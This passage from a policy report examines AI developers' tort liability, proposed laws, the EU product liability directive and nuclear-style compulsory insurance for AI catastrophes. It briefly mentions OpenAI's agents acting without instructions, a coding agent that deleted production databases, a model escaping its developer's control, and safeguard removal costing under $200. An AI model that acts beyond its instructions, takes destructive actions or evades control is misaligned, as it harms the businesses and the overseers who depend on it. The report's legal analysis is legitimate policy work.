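OpenAI's agents acted without instructions from an outsider, but many feared catastrophes involve a criminal who uses a model as a tool. In those cases, a developer would argue that the criminal's choice broke the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Courts usually reject that argument if the danger of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

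Suits over terrorist attacks have depended heavily on whether the defendant could have foreseen the danger. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a company that they said had made the fertiliser in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), an appeals court held that the company could not have been expected to foresee the bombing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, a federal judge in New York let victims sue the airlines, and Boeing over its cockpit doors. He considered hijacking a foreseeable danger that security checks and cockpit doors are meant to reduce.

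A developer that tests whether its model helps with cyberattacks, and publishes a framework for preventing them, looks more like the airlines than the fertiliser company. It has identified the crime in advance and trained the model to refuse to assist.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions favour developers, but they are narrower than they appear. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman sued social media companies for letting the group use their services. The Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack. It reasoned that they had provided the same service to everyone, and that failing to remove terrorists did not amount to consciously taking part in a killing. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that gun makers aided illegal sales to traffickers,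 even if the makers knew that some dealers made such sales.

Both decisions concern aiding and abetting, which requires a culpable state of mind. They do not decide whether a company is liable for negligence or a defective design. Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting because a 2005 federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. No similar statute protects AI developers.

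Under *Taamneh*, a company may also be liable when it gives unusual help to someone it knows to be dangerous. The Court discussed an older case in which a drug company kept supplying a small-town doctor with far more morphine than his patients could need. A developer that restores the account of a user it has flagged for violence is more like that drug company than is a developer that serves millions of people it knows nothing about.

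### Weights that a stranger has modified

A developer that publishes weights treats every recipient alike, as Twitter did, and usually doesn't know who they are, so an aiding-and-abetting claim against it would be very weak. A negligence claim would be stronger because researchers have shown that removing a model's safeguards costs less than $200, which makes it easy to foresee that some users will do it.

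The modification gives the developer another defence. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing, arguing that they could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. The appeals court ruled for the makers, partly because the fertiliser was not dangerous in that way until the bombers altered it.

States differ on whether a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by changes to its product that it could foresee. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court refused to hold a machine's maker liable for a design defect after the buyer had cut a hole in the safety gate. The same court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a maker may still have to warn users about removing a guard. Warning users does little for someone attacked by a stranger using an altered model. The victim's better argument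 is that safeguards users can cheaply train away were never adequate, so releasing the model was careless.

Developers often publish weights under a licence that disclaims all liability, as the MIT licence on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 does. A disclaimer can prevent a downloader who accepted the licence from suing, but it does not bind a hospital patient who never saw the licence and was hurt when someone used the model to attack the hospital. A licence could also require the downloader to compensate the developer for any claims, but an attacker is unlikely to have the money.

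An American court may have no jurisdiction over a foreign publisher. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker who had lost four fingers in a British machine sued its manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the suit because the manufacturer had not directed its business at the state, even though an American distributor sold its machines across the country. A Chinese laboratory that posts weights worldwide may have even less connection to a particular state. The victim would also have to serve the lawsuit through the Chinese authorities and then find assets to collect from.

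### Bills that would extend or limit liability

The AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products, would also bar foreign developers from offering their systems in the United States until they appoint an agent there who can receive lawsuits. That would make it easier to start a suit, but a laboratory that only posts files online could ignore the requirement. The bill would leave states free to pass stronger protections.

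A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have gone further by making developers strictly liable to people who were not using the model when the model did something that would be a tort if a human did it. A victim like Hugging Face would not have had to prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. The bill did not become law that year.

Other bills would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield them from suits over errors that professionals such as doctors make with AI tools, if the developers publish certain information about their models. In Illinois, SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would have removed ordinary negligence claims in the cases where damages already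 deter too little. Illinois enacted a separate bill, SB 315, in July.

Congress could also override state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Depending on its wording, a statute based on that recommendation might block only fines or might also block damages suits. Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends in January 2027.

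### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union has already legislated that software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes AI systems. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that a defect caused the damage. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract.

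The directive does not treat information as a product, so it draws a distinction similar to the one that troubled the court in *Garcia*. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its clean-up costs.

Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A university that publishes weights for research would probably qualify. Moonshot would have more difficulty with Kimi K3, because the model's licence requires large commercial users to sign a separate agreement. Z.ai's position is less clear, since anyone can use GLM-5.2 freely, but the company may publish its models partly to win paying customers.

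A company that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the model, although the model's original publisher is not. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can also be liable as its manufacturer. An injured European may therefore have a nearby company to sue even when the weights came from a university or from China. But there may be no such company if a criminal runs the weights on his own computer. The directive also doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so a victim who wins in court may still go unpaid if the developer is bankrupt.

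## Compulsory insurance: the nuclear liability scheme as a model

A victim who wins in court against a bankrupt developer collects very little. American states dealt with the same problem on the roads by making drivers buy insurance. Massachusetts was the first, in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Advocates of compulsory AI insurance usually point to nuclear power instead, because a reactor accident, like an AI catastrophe, could cost far more than the company responsible can pay.

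### What insurance adds to liability

Compulsory insurance guarantees victims some money, up to the policy's limit. It also makes the developer pay for a risk before anyone is hurt. A company may discount damages that a court might award in ten years, but it can't ignore a premium due this year. If a year's cover cost $150 million and the insurer cut the premium by a third for better isolation of test systems, the developer would save $50 million that year. The insurer would also want to check the isolation, since it would have to pay claims if the isolation failed.

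Insurance can make people less careful too, because someone else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing outweigh moral hazard. He expects that mostly where a company had too little reason to be careful in the first place, as a developer does if it could never pay for the catastrophe it risks. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which insures AI agents. He says that it did not fund the research.)

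Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping its customer avoid blame rather than prevent harm. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) describes lawyers, supplied by insurers after cyberattacks, who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company to avoid creating evidence against it. He would pair compulsory insurance with strict liability, under which an insurer gains much less from hiding carelessness.

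### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get a private nuclear industry started. Electric companies wanted a limit on what one accident could cost them, and insurers would not sell them enough cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, administers the scheme.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the US nuclear liability scheme works now. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident costs the public more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so the shared payments can reach $15.0 billion. The site's own policy brings the total to $15.5 billion,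 and a 5 per cent surcharge on the shared payments can raise it to about $16.3 billion.

The operators owe nothing above that limit. Allen describes the federal government as backing both layers, but the Act does not guarantee victims compensation beyond the limit. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

In return for the limit, operators accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defences. A victim does not have to find out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was careless. But collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years, because no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

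The worst American accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the insurers had $140 million available and sent adjusters to advance living expenses to evacuated families. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has ever reached the shared layer, so nobody knows how readily the operators would pay.

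Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If an accident at a single American reactor cost that much, the industry would pay about 18 per cent of it. Fukushima involved three reactors, for which the American limit would be $47.8 billion. The scheme's supporters reply that victims get assured money sooner than they might through ordinary lawsuits. Even without a limit, an operator could pay no more than it owned.

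That second reply works only if the limit is higher than what the company could pay. Investors reportedly value Anthropic at more than $900 billion, so a $16 billion limit might well reduce what it would owe. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a limit far above what AI developers could pay themselves. He suggests that raising it much beyond $200 billion would probably lead them to do less business rather than take more care.

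### The same sum with five developers

The nuclear industry can raise $15 billion because it has so many reactors. If five AI developers each paid $158 million, the pool would hold $790 million, about half of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright case.

| Size of the shared pool | Each of 95 reactors pays | Each of five developers pays |
|---|---|---|
| $0.79 billion | $8.3 million | $158 million |
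| $15 billion | $158 million | $3 billion |
| $90 billion (damage at Fukushima) | $947 million | $18 billion |

The largest developers could perhaps afford $3 billion each. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report from AIUC with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches such a scheme. According to Allen, it would combine about $500 million of private cover with an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers split a $20 billion pool equally, each would pay $4 billion.

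After a reactor accident, the other operators can usually go on selling electricity to cover what they owe, although Japan shut down its remaining reactors after Fukushima. An AI catastrophe might frighten investors away from all five developers at once, so that each owed billions just when it could no longer raise the money. A law could protect victims better by making the developers pay in advance or post security, but that would tie up money the companies want for chips.

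Allen has a different objection. The United States has about a hundred reactors at known addresses under one regulator, and a nuclear accident happens in one place, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator. This is a good reason not to use the nuclear scheme for ordinary business losses from AI. It is less convincing for a model that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a weapon, because only a few companies build the models most likely to do either.

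### Whether nuclear insurers made reactors safer

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the $500 million site policies. Trout reports that the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. The institute once helped force out two of a utility's top executives by showing warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the NRC.

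Insurers may also have judged the danger better than officials did. According to Trout, insurers estimated in the 1970s that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. He says critical safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, and he credits insurers with much of the decline.

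It is hard to tell how much credit insurers deserve for the improvement in nuclear safety, because it had several causes. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the same year as the accident. Premiums are probably too small to explain much of the improvement. The NRC puts the average premium at about $1.5 million per site in 2025, whereas a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year. Insurers' inspections are a more plausible influence than premium discounts, because insurers can withdraw cover that a plant must have.

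Cyber insurance is the main evidence on the other side. Allen summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price, checked their customers' security superficially and arguably financed criminals by reimbursing ransoms. An insurer with stricter demands could lose customers to a more lenient competitor. American Nuclear Insurers does not have this problem, because it has no competitor for the site policies. If that explains the difference, a law that only required AI developers to buy insurance, from any insurer, would probably lead to the same problems as cyber insurance.

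### Exclusions and specialist cover

Insurers have been removing AI from ordinary business policies. Many of these policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. ISO issued three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, while CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products.

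Allen counts more than 60 insurers that have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and says the regulators have approved over 80 per cent of requests. Insurers with permission may not use it; AIG, for one, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording goes further than ISO's. It would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of a mere accusation. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that in 2026 the insurance broker Marsh told leading insurers that such exclusions were a "backward step".

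Insurance policies that don't mention AI may still cover it. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies. AIUC sells an alternative, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry consider these warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

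Cyber insurers, by contrast, have started to cover AI explicitly, but often for small sums. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It also warns that cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder. When a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production databases in April 2026, it used valid credentials, so there was no intrusion to trigger such a policy.

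A few specialists insure AI directly. Munich Re and AIUC each offer up to $50 million of cover, and OpenAI has reportedly assembled about $300 million. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

The available catastrophe cover would be expensive. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of it to cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. By comparison, a nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or about 0.2 per cent.

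### Why AI losses are hard to price

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects ten losses a year, totalling $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number will typically vary by about three either way, so $200 million in premiums and reserves will almost always be enough.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the 1 per cent is the chance that the model fails for everyone. The insurer's average loss is still $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. Adding customers no longer makes the total more predictable, and it increases the loss in the bad year.

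Insurers also have little idea what a typical AI loss costs. Allen's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Developers know much more than insurers about how their models work, and when a developer restricts access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, an insurer may not be able to test it.

Trout thinks people exaggerate the lack of data. A tester can attack a live AI model cheaply, thousands of times, whereas nobody could cause a trial meltdown in a reactor. These tests help an insurer estimate how often a safeguard fails, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people a failure would hurt. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also expect the present worries to prove exaggerated, and point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims.

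### Proposals for a mandate

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has asked governments to make AI companies carry insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout's proposal is the most detailed. In 2024 he proposed making frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. By 2025 he had added terms for the insurance. Only a few developers would need it, and it would cover only catastrophes, but it would have to pay up to at least about $2 billion and could not exclude weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong credit rating. Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that moves money within the company without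 bringing in an outside inspector.

Trout concedes that nobody would sell this policy today. He expects insurers to stop offering cover well below $2 billion, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to offer cover through a joint pool, as he says happened with American Nuclear Insurers.

Two billion dollars is 0.2 per cent of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the policy would do little for most victims. The main argument for it is the inspections. Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, also favours compulsory insurance, with the amount set by how dangerous a model proves in tests. In California, though, that insurance could not cover the punitive damages, because the state does not let insurers pay them for a customer.

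Allen would wait, and recommends first collecting data on incidents and preparing a federal backstop that pays only after private insurers and the industry have paid their share. Such a law must define what triggers payment, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". In a similar dispute over wording, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

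No American law appears to require a frontier developer to insure against catastrophe. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or other means. In June 2026, Connecticut authorised its government to license up to five bodies to verify AI systems. Developers do not have to take part, but insurers could use the results. Allen recommends this model, which was developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored his research.

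Legislatures have the authority to make businesses buy insurance. The nuclear scheme enforces its insurance requirement through licensing, since nobody may run a reactor without an NRC licence. AI models have no equivalent licence, so a state would have to fine uninsured developers or bar them from selling access in the state. If Illinois passed such a law, either measure would bind a San Francisco company with customers in Chicago.

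### When required insurance restricts speech

A law that made newspapers buy libel insurance before printing would surely face a First Amendment challenge. Courts have considered similar requirements for marches. In 1977, after a Nazi group announced plans to demonstrate in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived, the village required $350,000 of insurance for large parades. The group could not find an insurer. In *Collin v. Smith* (1978), a federal appeals court held that the village could not enforce the requirement against the group, but did not rule out every insurance requirement for marches.

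If courts treated releasing a model as speech, *Collin* would be a serious problem for a $2 billion insurance mandate. When no insurer sells the required policy, the requirement works as a ban. The mandate also lets private insurers decide who can release a model, without having to give reasons or meet a deadline, which is worse than the official discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. A joint pool that had to insure every developer at a published rate would remove much of this objection. But the pool could not refuse to cover a dangerous model, and refusal is an insurer's strongest means of control.

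The price can raise a separate free-speech problem. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), a Georgia county let an official charge up to $1,000 a day for a parade permit, depending partly on the expected cost of keeping order. The Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4. To set the fee, the official had to guess how angrily onlookers would react to the message, so unpopular speakers would pay more.

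An insurer that covered everything a chatbot said would similarly charge more for one that discussed controversial subjects, because more people would sue. The insurer is a private company, but the state would be forcing the developer to pay its price. A mandate limited to catastrophes is legally safer, though a premium that rose because a model explains how to grow a pathogen would still resemble the fee in *Forsyth*. These cases matter much less if courts decide that outputs and weights are not speech.

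Gun owners have also challenged insurance requirements, under the Second Amendment. San Jose, California, requires them to have a policy that covers accidents with their guns. In 2022 a federal judge refused to block the rule, which she compared with nineteenth-century laws that made some armed people post a bond. New Jersey required people who carry handguns in public to have $300,000 of cover, and in 2023 another federal judge blocked that requirement while the case continued. Neither ruling is much of a guide to how courts would treat an insurance requirement for AI, because the Second Amendment test depends on history in a way that free-speech law does not. San Jose's rule was also easy to obey, because the city set no minimum amount and an ordinary home insurance policy can satisfy it, while frontier developers have no such policy to buy.

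A mandate would also give officials a new way to punish critics. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their links with gun groups. The National Rifle Association alleged that she also offered to go easy on unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if Lloyd's stopped insuring such groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was nevertheless immune from damages.

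If a developer could not lawfully operate without insurance and only one pool sold it, an official might be able to close the company with one phone call to the pool. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that easy to imagine. Officials may still insist that insurers take safety seriously. David Sacks, now on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors for a safety problem that staff had reported under the White House accord. That would be lawful in principle, provided officials did not use it to punish companies for what they said.

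### Who would pay for a free release

A state could require a developer to buy insurance before publishing a model's weights. This is the form of compulsory insurance most like a prior restraint, because the developer would need an insurer's consent to publish. Requiring the developer to carry insurance whether or not it publishes anything would be easier to defend.

An insurer could test a model before its weights were released but would have no control over it afterwards. Liability policies usually last a year, while copies of the weights can last indefinitely. A developer could insure the year of release and then let the policy lapse, so the law would have to require either many years of cover or one large payment at the start. Few insurers would want to offer cover on either basis.

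At Trout's prices, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A company that sells access to a hosted model can pass this cost on to its customers, but a university that gives its model weights away has no customers to charge. A Chinese laboratory that posts its weights online could ignore the law.

The companies that run open-weight models for others could pay the premiums instead. An American cloud provider that sells access to Kimi K3 earns money from it and has to obey American law, and its insurer could inspect how it monitors its users. But nobody would pay a premium for a copy that a criminal runs on his own machines.

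A tax on advanced chips or rented computing could also provide money for victims in that case, without requiring anyone to get permission to publish. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund already works this way, mainly through a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout expects funds of this kind to produce the worst moral hazard, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate. The tax would give a developer no new reason to test its model before posting the weights.
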